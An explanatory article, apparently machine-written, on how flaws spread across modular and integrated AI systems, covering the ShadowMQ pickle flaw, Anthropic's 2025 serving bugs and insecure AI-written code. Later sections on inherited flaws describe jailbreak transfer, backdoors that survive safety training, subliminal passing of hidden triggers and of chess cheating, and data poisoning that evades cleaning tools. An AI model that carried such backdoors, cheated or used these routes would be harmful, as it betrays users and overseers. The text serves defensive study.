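# Modular and integrated AI systems: how flaws are shared, how failures spread, and what diversity prevents

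## Modular systems, integrated systems and shared flaws

A modular system is divided into parts that do separate jobs and pass information to one another in agreed forms. Some AI systems are modular. Others are integrated, meaning that a single trained model takes in raw input and produces the finished output. This choice affects how far a failure spreads. A separate property, how much a system has in common with other systems, affects how many of them fail together. Both subjects are older than today's AI. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who also studied organisations, described divisible systems in 1962, and in 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and several co-authors warned about the danger of most computers running the same operating system.

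### Modules, interfaces and whole models

A *module* is a part of a system that does one job and that engineers can test or replace separately. An *interface* is the agreed form in which one module passes information to another. An *integrated system* is trained or built as a whole, without internal boundaries where an engineer could check its work.

Voice assistants can be modular or integrated. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chained pipeline in which one module turns speech into text, a language model with its tools works out a reply, and a third module turns the reply into speech. Because the modules pass text to each other, a developer can store the transcript, run a policy check before the language model responds, and swap out any of the three parts. The guide also describes an integrated alternative, a single model that interprets the audio, decides what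 to do and speaks the answer.

*Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), finds that errors are easier to locate in a pipeline than in a single model, provided someone can observe the stages. However, a pipeline's delays add up, errors pass from stage to stage, and converting speech to text discards tone of voice and overlapping talk. A single model can keep those cues, but its decisions are harder to see.

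Many products fall between modular and integrated, so it helps to ask where a system has boundaries as well as whether it has any. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) sorts speech systems into three levels: models that work directly in units of sound, text models trained jointly with a speech encoder and decoder, and full pipelines. OpenAI's GPT-Live is another hybrid. One model listens and speaks at the same time and passes the reasoning to a separate backend, so the system has a boundary between conversation and reasoning but none between hearing and speaking.

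A team of agents is modular in another way, because a developer can test or replace each agent separately. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The agents in a team may still be copies of one another or run on closely related models. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how to run several copies of the company's coding agent that share a task list and exchange messages. In an earlier research system from Anthropic, a lead agent on the model Claude Opus 4 directed subagents on Claude Sonnet 4.

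### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a parable to explain why complex systems so often consist of stable smaller parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes a subassembly with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about nine times in ten. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but Simon calculated that Tempus would still take roughly 4,000 times as long.

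The parable concerns how complex systems get built. Simon used a second example, a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, to explain how they behave once running. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For a given temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and slowly across a room wall. No heat flows directly between cubicles that have no wall in common. If temperatures start out uneven throughout the building, each room evens out internally after some hours while the rooms still differ, and after some days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

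A fault in a modular system can spread like heat from a fire in one cubicle. The room walls delay the heat but do not stop it for good, and one thermometer per room is enough to detect it. A speech pipeline fits this picture only partly. Its interface is narrow, since only text gets through, and this makes the pipeline easy to inspect. But its parts are not weakly linked, because the language model depends on that text for everything it does, and one wrong word can change the answer.

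### Why a mixture of experts is not modular in this sense

Some large language models appear modular internally. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers each contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the experts and the router together.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tested whether some of a model's experts can work without the others. Their models had 128 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. For a given subject, such as mathematics or biology, they kept only the most relevant experts. A standard model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when it kept a quarter of its experts, and about 15 when it kept an eighth. Its experts had specialised in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, so a passage on any one subject drew on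 most of them. A second model had the same architecture, but was trained with all tokens in a document restricted to one limited pool of experts. It lost only about 1 point with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth. The architecture alone therefore does not make the experts separable, but training can.

Damage to a single expert can also affect the rest of the model. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed 3 of the 6,144 experts in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average over nine benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4. In DeepSeek-R1, removing 10 of 15,677 experts cut the average on five reasoning tests from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing experts at random had almost no effect on either model. The critical experts are in early layers and output extremely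 large values, which the model adds to the running state that every later layer uses. Deleting an expert only roughly approximates a flaw in it, and a subtly wrong expert might do less harm or more. Still, both models depended heavily on a few experts that nothing in the design identifies.

Researchers disagree about how specialised experts are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) identifies experts that concentrate on broad topics, while *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds specialisation in individual neurons, with subjects that overlap and are not clearly divided between experts. The dispute matters less for containing faults than it seems, because a part with a recognisable job can still be impossible to isolate.

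### From flaw to failure

Dependability engineering, the study of what makes systems trustworthy, has standard terms for how a defect leads to its consequences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three stages. A *fault* is the cause. An *error* is the resulting incorrect part of the system's state. A *failure* is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Faults in this sense include outside causes, such as a burst of radiation. A *flaw* is narrower. It is a defect in code, data, specification or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and it may lie dormant until some input triggers it. An *adversarial input* is one that someone designs to cause a failure.

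*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes a case that shows the whole chain. A spoken question mentioned a mountie at a subway, and the right answer was Toronto. The pipeline's speech recogniser had a weakness in recognising the word "mountie", which was harmless until somebody said it. The recogniser wrote "Amante" instead, and this wrong transcript was the error. When the transcript crossed the interface to the language model, the recogniser had failed. That failure was an outside fault for the language model, which had lost the only clue to Canada and answered New York.

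Most errors spread less far, because a later step may overwrite the wrong value or never use it. Billa also compared two pipelines with the same language model, differing only in the size of their recogniser. On tasks where the words alone suffice, their answers agreed almost perfectly (0.93 to 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), even though the smaller recogniser made more mistakes.

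Failures are *correlated* when several systems fail on the same occasions more often than expected from their separate failure rates. Failures that come from one shared source are *common-cause failures*. Correlation does not prove a shared source. Avižienis and colleagues point out that independent faults sometimes produce similar errors, and related faults sometimes produce different ones.

### Two questions

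Does a failure spread within one system? Does the same flaw sit in many systems? Discussions of AI risk often run the two together.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) frames the second question in terms of portfolio theory. If each agent runs its own model, a fault stays local and its effect averages out as the number of agents grows. If all the agents run one model, the fault reaches them all at once, and adding agents does not reduce its effect. The paper's figures are illustrations with chosen parameters, so they establish the distinction but not its size. The claim that a fault stays local also assumes that agents do not pass on their mistakes, which is the first question. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three causes separately: hand-offs in free-form text, the lack of any check on the overall task, and the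 use of one model across agents. It names cascading failures as a possible result of each.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, published by Geer and co-authors on 24 September 2003, brought the worry about sameness into computing. It blamed the Internet's frailty on Microsoft's operating-system monopoly and complex code, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An attack that works on one copy of Windows works on every copy with the same flaw, so an attacker can develop it once and use it almost everywhere, even if no single machine is unusually weak. Fields planted with a single crop have the same problem, and computing took the term *monoculture* from farming to mean a population of systems so alike that one flaw or attack affects most of them.

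Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake, which had Microsoft as a client. Peter Gutmann, a co-author, told the NZ Herald that "if everyone was using Linux we'd have the same problem", meaning that the argument about sameness did not depend on the complaint about Microsoft's code. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would use code scrambling to make its copies less alike, which still left one product dominant.

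*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces how the idea reached machine learning. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often systems that share components reject the same people.

### Four cases

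A system's *lineage* is the code, weights, teacher models and data it descends from. Many systems descend from a *base model*, a trained model that developers train further to make other models. Others descend from a teacher through *distillation*, in which developers train a student model on the teacher's outputs. Lineage and internal structure vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Shared lineage | Separate lineages |
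|---|---|---|
| **Modular** | A team of agents that all run one language model | A voice pipeline with a recogniser, language model and voice from three developers |
| **Integrated** | Several models distilled from one teacher | Speech models on unrelated base models |

The modular team with shared parts is the most deceptive of the four, because the check at each boundary has the same weakness as the work it checks. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method, review one another's work and report to a chief investment agent. The paper warns that if all of them run the same language model, the apparent diversification can turn into "a single hidden bet". Ordinary optimisation programs construct the portfolios, so the danger lies in how the language models judge the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes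 the same argument about software: if one model writes the code, defends it and tests it, a flaw of a kind that the model tends to miss can pass all three stages. People who monitor such a team see unanimous approval, which, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) points out, looks exactly like a system working as intended.

When modules come from separate model lineages, a bad output can still pass from one module to the next, but the next module has some chance of catching it. For this reason, the portfolio paper suggests using a different model family for each category of agent. These families may not be fully separate, however, since Gradient Institute notes that models from different developers can share data, architecture and training techniques.

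In the integrated row, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's developers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into both Qwen and Llama models. The distilled models have different family names but the same teacher. The speech models Ultravox, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2-Audio, built on Qwen2-7B, come much closer to the fourth case.

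Billa also tested four integrated speech models and matched three of them, including Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, each with a pipeline that used the same base language model. When Ultravox and its matching pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On common-sense questions, they chose the same wrong answer 85% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In 81% of the shared news errors, both systems had the words right, so the error came from the language model. Ambiguity explains some of the overlap, since a story about Cisco and Microsoft forming a partnership could reasonably count as business or technology. But pairs with the same base model overlapped more than pairs with different ones, and ambiguity alone would not produce that gap. Replacing Ultravox with a pipeline on the same Llama model would provide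 a readable transcript but leave many of the same wrong answers.

An integrated system does not always inherit the flaws of its matching pipeline. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its pipeline less closely than Ultravox did with its own, scoring 0.54 to 0.85 on the agreement scale, compared with 0.75 to 0.93 for Ultravox.

### Where sharing happens

Systems can have something in common at several layers, and two products that differ at one may be identical at another.

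- **Code.** Developers use the same libraries and copy functions from one project into another.
- **Weights.** Products may run the same model, or models that developers have tuned from the same base.
- **Data.** Models with no weights in common can learn the same mistake from overlapping training text or from one teacher's outputs.
- **Specification.** Avižienis and colleagues count specifications among the things that can contain faults. If the document leaves out a dangerous condition, teams that write every line separately may all leave it out.
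- **Running services.** Applications that use GPT-Live can send their reasoning to a model that OpenAI hosts. An outage or a bad update there reaches all of them at the same moment, even if their own code is sound.

The last layer is repaired differently from the others. A hosted service has one operator, who can fix it for everyone at once. Code, weights and data spread as copies, and even after the original is corrected, each copy keeps the flaw until someone finds and replaces that copy.

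## How one coding flaw reaches many AI systems

Developers of AI products mainly end up sharing code by linking to the same library, copying source files from each other's projects, or using AI models that tend to write similar code. How the code came to be shared affects how a flaw is repaired. Copied files have to be repaired one by one, and nobody has a list of where to look for the flaw in AI-written code.

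### ShadowMQ

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring software as it runs, described a flaw its researchers had found in multiple AI projects. They named the pattern ShadowMQ.

The affected programs are inference servers, which load a trained model and answer requests to it. One server can run many different models. SGLang, for example, supports Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, so two products with unrelated models may still depend on the same server code. A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that have to exchange messages. The affected projects sent these messages with the ZeroMQ messaging library and unpacked them with pickle, a module included with Python.

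Pickle turns a Python object into bytes and back again. According to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, a pickle file contains data together with instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions while it loads the file. Whoever wrote the bytes can therefore choose code for the receiving machine to run. This does no harm when a program reads back its own files, but on a network connection that accepts messages from anyone, it can give a stranger control of the machine. The center recommends formats such as JSON, or tools such as msgpack, which are meant to carry data without instructions.

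Oligo first noticed the flaw in 2024, in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running Llama models. Llama Stack used `recv_pyobj`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library, pyzmq, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Llama Stack did not check who had sent the message. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. Oligo then looked at other inference servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve.

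Some of this code was copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no comparable evidence of copying for the other projects. The Llama Stack flaw was found first, but that doesn't make it the source of the others, although The Hacker News, a security news site, called it the root cause. Programmers at Meta and Nvidia may have chosen the same convenient library function without copying a file. According to Oligo, the function's documentation gave little warning of the risk.

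| Project | Evidence of copying | Repair | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | None given | JSON replaced pickle, October 2024 | Fixed |
| vLLM | None given | A newer engine without the flaw became the default | Maintainers chose not to fix the old engine |
| TensorRT-LLM | None given | Check on who sent each message, May 2025 | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Max Server | Logic from vLLM and SGLang | msgpack replaced pickle, June 2025 | Fixed |
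| SGLang | "Adapted from vLLM" | Several partial fixes | Related flaws still open on 30 July 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None given | None | Unfixed in November 2025 |

The harm ShadowMQ could have done is hard to estimate. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use, but many of the connections may not have unpickled anything. Oligo also demonstrated the flaw on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server in its own tests, though this is not evidence that an actual attack took place.

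Modularity probably helped this flaw spread, which complicates the idea that modular design limits damage. The flaw was in the interface code that let one process communicate with another. A file that does one clearly defined job is easy to test and replace, and for the same reason it is easy to copy into another project.

### Repairing the copies

Meta's repair in October 2024 did not fix the flaw in the other projects. Each needed its own report and patch, and the maintainers chose different remedies. Modular, like Meta, switched to a format meant only for data. Nvidia added an authentication code that a sender can compute only with a secret key. The code restricts who can send a message but not what the message can contain, so it protects the server only while the key stays secret.

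The vLLM maintainers, by contrast, say they decided not to fix their flaw, although Oligo lists it as fixed in May 2025. Their advisory appears in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, as *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*. The flaw affected only the old V0 engine, and only when a user split a model across several machines. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and a fix would have required extensive changes. The maintainers advised anyone still using that setup to keep it on a secure network.

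This decision was reasonable for vLLM's own users, since most of them would get the newer V1 engine with an ordinary update. It didn't help projects that had copied the old code, whose developers may not know that vLLM's maintainers have stopped relying on the original.

Flaws of this kind kept appearing in SGLang for months after its initial fixes. Oligo reported in November 2025 that those fixes were incomplete. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center published three more pickle flaws in SGLang, two of them in components that received messages through ZeroMQ without checking the sender. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three. On 16 July, the CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same combination of pickle and unchecked ZeroMQ messages in another component. There was no patch,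 and the maintainers had not replied.

Two weeks later the CERT Coordination Center announced six further SGLang flaws, again without patches. One let dangerous pickle content past a filter meant to stop it. The filter blocks only the items on a list, so it can miss anything its programmers did not think to include. Repairing one component at a time had left in place the design that produced the flaws. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but on 30 July pickle was still the default for messages between SGLang's processes.

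The pattern kept appearing in other projects. In April, CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reported it in KTransformers, a framework for speeding up language models. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* describes it in LMDeploy, another inference server, whose developers fixed it in version 0.16.0. LMDeploy had called the same pyzmq function as Llama Stack. These projects may have copied older code, or their programmers may have made the same choice independently.

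### Repairing a shared library

When a library has a flaw, its maintainers can fix it once, and every project that installs the new version gets the fix. The fix doesn't reach projects that stay on an old version or have pasted part of the library into their own code.

Fixing a shared library works well when the library itself is faulty, but less well when it works as designed and other programmers use it unsafely. The Hacker News reported that pyzmq had also addressed the ShadowMQ issue, but months later HOL's notice about LMDeploy still described `recv_pyobj` as unpickling what it receives. The pyzmq maintainers could not remove that behaviour without breaking programs that use it safely between trusted processes, so each project still had to stop using the function on open connections.

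A shared flaw can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One involved a flaw in XLA:TPU, the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one of the more probable ones. Anthropic found the most probable tokens with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, where they would hardly matter. Because of the compiler flaw, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

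An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler flaw. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token occasionally disappeared. They later traced that problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, with some steps using 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. In late August 2025 they released code that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. Without it, the compiler flaw began to affect users.

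The flaw definitely affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. These models have different weights, so comparing their weights would not have revealed what they had in common. Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the problem there. Anthropic then protected its own models by switching to an exact method of finding the top tokens. It was also working with the XLA:TPU team to correct the compiler, which would help others who used the same operation.

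The second bug was a configuration mistake on Anthropic's TPU servers. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not see it.

The third flaw sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach Bedrock until 18 September. So even a company that runs its own service may need two weeks to get a fix to everyone.

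Unlike an outage, which everyone notices at once, these bugs looked random. They caused different symptoms on different platforms, and users gave conflicting reports because only some were affected. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

### Code written by AI models

AI-written programs can share a flaw even when they have no library or copied file in common. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this, collected about 331,000 C programs written by nine models from five developers. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro 1.0 and several open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. The prompts asked for many kinds of program and did not mention security.

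After removing near-duplicates, the researchers ran each program through ESBMC, a model checker. It searches a program's possible runs for one that breaks a safety rule, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a value, and outputs any such run as proof. ESBMC had up to 500 seconds for each program. It found violations in 62.07% of them and verified 8.27% as free of the errors it can detect. It ran out of time on most of the others, so 62% is a minimum.

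The share of programs with a violation ranged from 51% for Llama 2 to 67% for Gemma. Tihanyi and colleagues describe the differences between models as minor. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the checker which shares an author with their study, states that flaw rates in this line of work vary substantially between models and prompts. A gap of 16 percentage points could support either description. Which mistakes the models made matters more for judging whether they share flaws.

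Two kinds of mistake made up between 60% and 76% of the violations in each model's code. One was unsafe use of `scanf`, a C function that reads typed input and can write past the end of the memory reserved for it. The other was use of a null pointer, a memory address that refers to nothing. Unsafe `scanf` was among the top three violations for every model, but it accounted for 43% of the violations in GPT-4o-mini's programs and only 9% in Llama 2's.

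The programs were not copies of one another. After removing near-duplicates within each model's output, the researchers searched across all nine models and found only 283 more. The varied prompts partly explain this low number, but a search for copied text would still miss most of the shared mistakes.

The 62% figure has two limitations. First, an attacker can't necessarily exploit every violation that a checker can prove. In one example from the study, GPT-4 wrote a short program that adds two numbers typed by the user, and ESBMC finds three violations in it. (When asked for a version without security flaws, GPT-4 removed none of the three.) Second, the checker looks for a fixed set of errors that are easy to make in C, so the models would show some similarity even if they had learned from different code.

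But the models had learned from fairly similar code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that their errors follow the insecure patterns in public code, so models trained on similar collections will tend to make the same errors. The ESBMC survey supports part of this explanation, finding that the flaws resemble those in human-written programs. The difference is that a few models now write code for a very large number of people, who might otherwise have made different mistakes.

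### Measurements from 2026

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini to write the same three small programs, of the kind an office worker might request: one to collect prices from a website, one to send a batch of emails and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 types of security flaw. Nine of these types appeared in code from all three products, and 14 appeared in code from at least two.

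This study is small, and its design may make the products look more alike than they are. The researchers told Claude Code to list at most five flaws per script. It reported 45 flaws in nine scripts, the most it could, so the totals would hide any difference between products. A single AI reviewer may also look for the same familiar problems each time. The overlap in types of flaw is more informative, and it suggests that the requests were part of the cause. None of the three requests mentioned security, so the checks added to each script depended on the product.

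Larger tests measure how often models write insecure code, but provide less evidence of whether they make the same mistakes. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools, including older models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o, and found flaws in at least 73% of the results. The tasks covered 12 of the most dangerous known types of weakness, so the rate for everyday requests could be lower. Veracode, which sells code-security products, tested 11 newer models on 80 tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). GPT-5.5 did best, writing secure code for 68% of them, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Across more than 100 models over four years, the average was 56%, with almost no improvement.

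The Veracode averages show that insecure code is common whichever model a developer picks, but they don't show whether the models fail on the same tasks. Two models that each fail half the time could fail on entirely different halves. Whether their failures overlap matters for schemes that take a vote among AI-written programs, because voting helps only when the models make different mistakes.

The evidence is more direct for a single model used many times. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) studied web applications written by six coding models. Each model tended to build a given feature in the same insecure way, even in applications with different purposes. As a result, the researchers could often predict an application's hidden flaws from its visible features, even for categories of application they had not used to identify the patterns.

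An attacker could use that regularity, because a weakness in one application is a clue to weaknesses in others written by the same model. Defenders can use it too, and the paper recommends testing the model for recurring flaws as well as scanning each finished program. If the model's developer trains a flaw away, code written afterwards should improve, but applications already in use will not change. Their owners may not remember which model wrote which part, and no "Adapted from" comment records it, so they have to look for that type of flaw in each program and repair it there.

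## How trained models inherit flaws

A flaw in a trained model is harder to locate than a flaw in code, where a programmer can point to the faulty function. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, and nobody can read off which of them cause a given flaw. Models can still end up with the same flaws, because a developer may start from another model's weights, train on another model's outputs, or train on much the same data as other developers. How to block a flaw depends on which of these routes it took.

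### Further training from one base model

Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that most developers *fine-tune* a released base model, training it further on a smaller set of examples suited to their product. Fine-tuning usually leaves the model's internal workings similar to the base model's. If the new examples never expose a weakness, the training does nothing to correct it.

*Jailbreaks* are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks made on a base model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks made on unrelated base models did. Someone who studies a public base model can therefore learn about the weaknesses of private products built on it.

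Flaws planted in a model can survive safety training. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs into code when the input contained a trigger. The model still did so after safety training. A likely reason is that safety training corrects behaviour that appears during training, and a backdoor doesn't appear if its trigger is absent.

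An accidental flaw is easier to remove if it shows up in ordinary use, because the developer can collect examples of the failure and train the model not to repeat it. But as with copied code, the fix doesn't carry over to models that other developers have already built from the same base model.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Some flaws that pass from teacher to student are visible in the training text. If the teacher gets a fact wrong, a developer who checks the text can find the error and delete it. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student picked up a trait of its teacher from training text that had no apparent connection with the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

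In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a student model, which never saw the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats far more often than it had before this training.

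Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the starting weights of the teacher and student. The instruction about cats slightly shifts the teacher's internal state, which slightly changes everything it outputs, including the numbers it chooses. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those choices most directly by learning a similar shift, which also makes it prefer cats. A student with different starting weights can learn the same numbers through a change unrelated to cats. In their experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with a common base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

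Traits more serious than a fondness for owls can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained three students with the same base model, each on about 90,000 lists of numbers from its teacher, with no names or French in them. The students answered in French for an average of 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%), compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

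In another of their experiments, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which gave them more information than the number lists alone. When a student saw only the teacher's chosen numbers, the French backdoor needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best. Dubiński and colleagues say their results show that such transfer is possible but do not establish how much it matters in commercial distillation.

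*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies a setup closer to practical use, in which student models learned from filtered records of a teacher agent at work. In one setting, the transfer of unsafe behaviour was 34.3 percentage points. In another, where the agents' tool calls actually ran, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control group, although results varied widely between training runs. Neither a keyword filter nor an automated auditor prevented the transfer. A teacher with a hidden trigger did not pass it on, but the trigger had only a weak effect on the teacher itself.

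### How much a shared base matters

In most later experiments too, transfer was strongest when the teacher and student had the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. All the students in this table trained on text from their teacher, without its output probabilities.

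| Teacher | Student | Trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | Naming cats | 57% to 80% of answers |
| Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 | Naming cats | A few percent, from none in 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | OLMo-3 | Naming cats | 1.7%, from 1.5% |
| OLMo-3 | Qwen2.5 | Naming cats | 1.2%, from 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.6 | Counting letters | 44% to 60% correct, from 27% |
| Qwen3.6 | Nemotron-3 | Counting letters | 9.5% correct, from 9.8% |

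The Nemotron student was capable of learning the task. When the researchers trained it on letter counting directly, it reached 80.9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) challenges the idea that a shared base is necessary. They ran thousands of trials with small models, varying the starting weights, the training data, its order, the model size and the architecture. They counted a student as affected only if its preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control student trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The rise was small, but far more students passed than chance would explain. Some of the strongest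 transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In one set of tests, the students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities at each position. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the transfer was stronger than from a teacher with the student's own base. Some of this transfer was not very subliminal, because the probabilities covered the animals' names even when the text mentioned no animals. In a related test with a smaller Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student, almost no transfer remained when Tang and colleagues excluded the names from training.

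A different base model therefore blocks most of the effect when the student learns from unrelated numbers, but developers should not count on it when distilling from probabilities or ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait crossed between model families through natural-language text. Commercial distillation uses such text much more than lists of numbers.

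### What interrupts the transfer

The signal seems to be concentrated in the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which leaving those tokens out of the student's training removed most of the transfer. However, to find them, a developer needs some idea of which trait to look for, and won't have one if the flaw is unsuspected.

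Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. The effect also vanished when they retrained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer after retraining all the weights of a Pythia model, so full retraining is not a dependable defence.

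A trait that depends on the opening instructions may never appear in a product that uses different ones, but a tester who uses the wrong instructions will miss it in a product where it does appear. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that contained statements about people's love of bears. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the preference to its students. Two teachers can therefore look the same in tests and affect their students differently, so it is worth testing the students as well.

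### Overlapping training data

Models with unrelated weights and no common teacher may still have trained on the same bad data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reviews experiments on *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a developer's training data. Schuster and colleagues used a few crafted files to steer a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions, and could target a single project. Aghakhani and colleagues hid the harmful material in parts of files that the model never reproduces word for word, which defeated cleaning tools that look for known patterns. Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning the huge collections of web text used for training is practical at modest cost.

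Together these results make it plausible that one poisoned source could affect several companies' models, although each experiment tested only part of the process. Buying models from different companies offers limited protection because their training data can overlap, which leads to ordinary shared mistakes and can also expose the models to the same poisoned data.

Deleting a poisoned page does not change models already trained on it, and their developers may not know that the page was in their data.

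### Add-on weights and merged models

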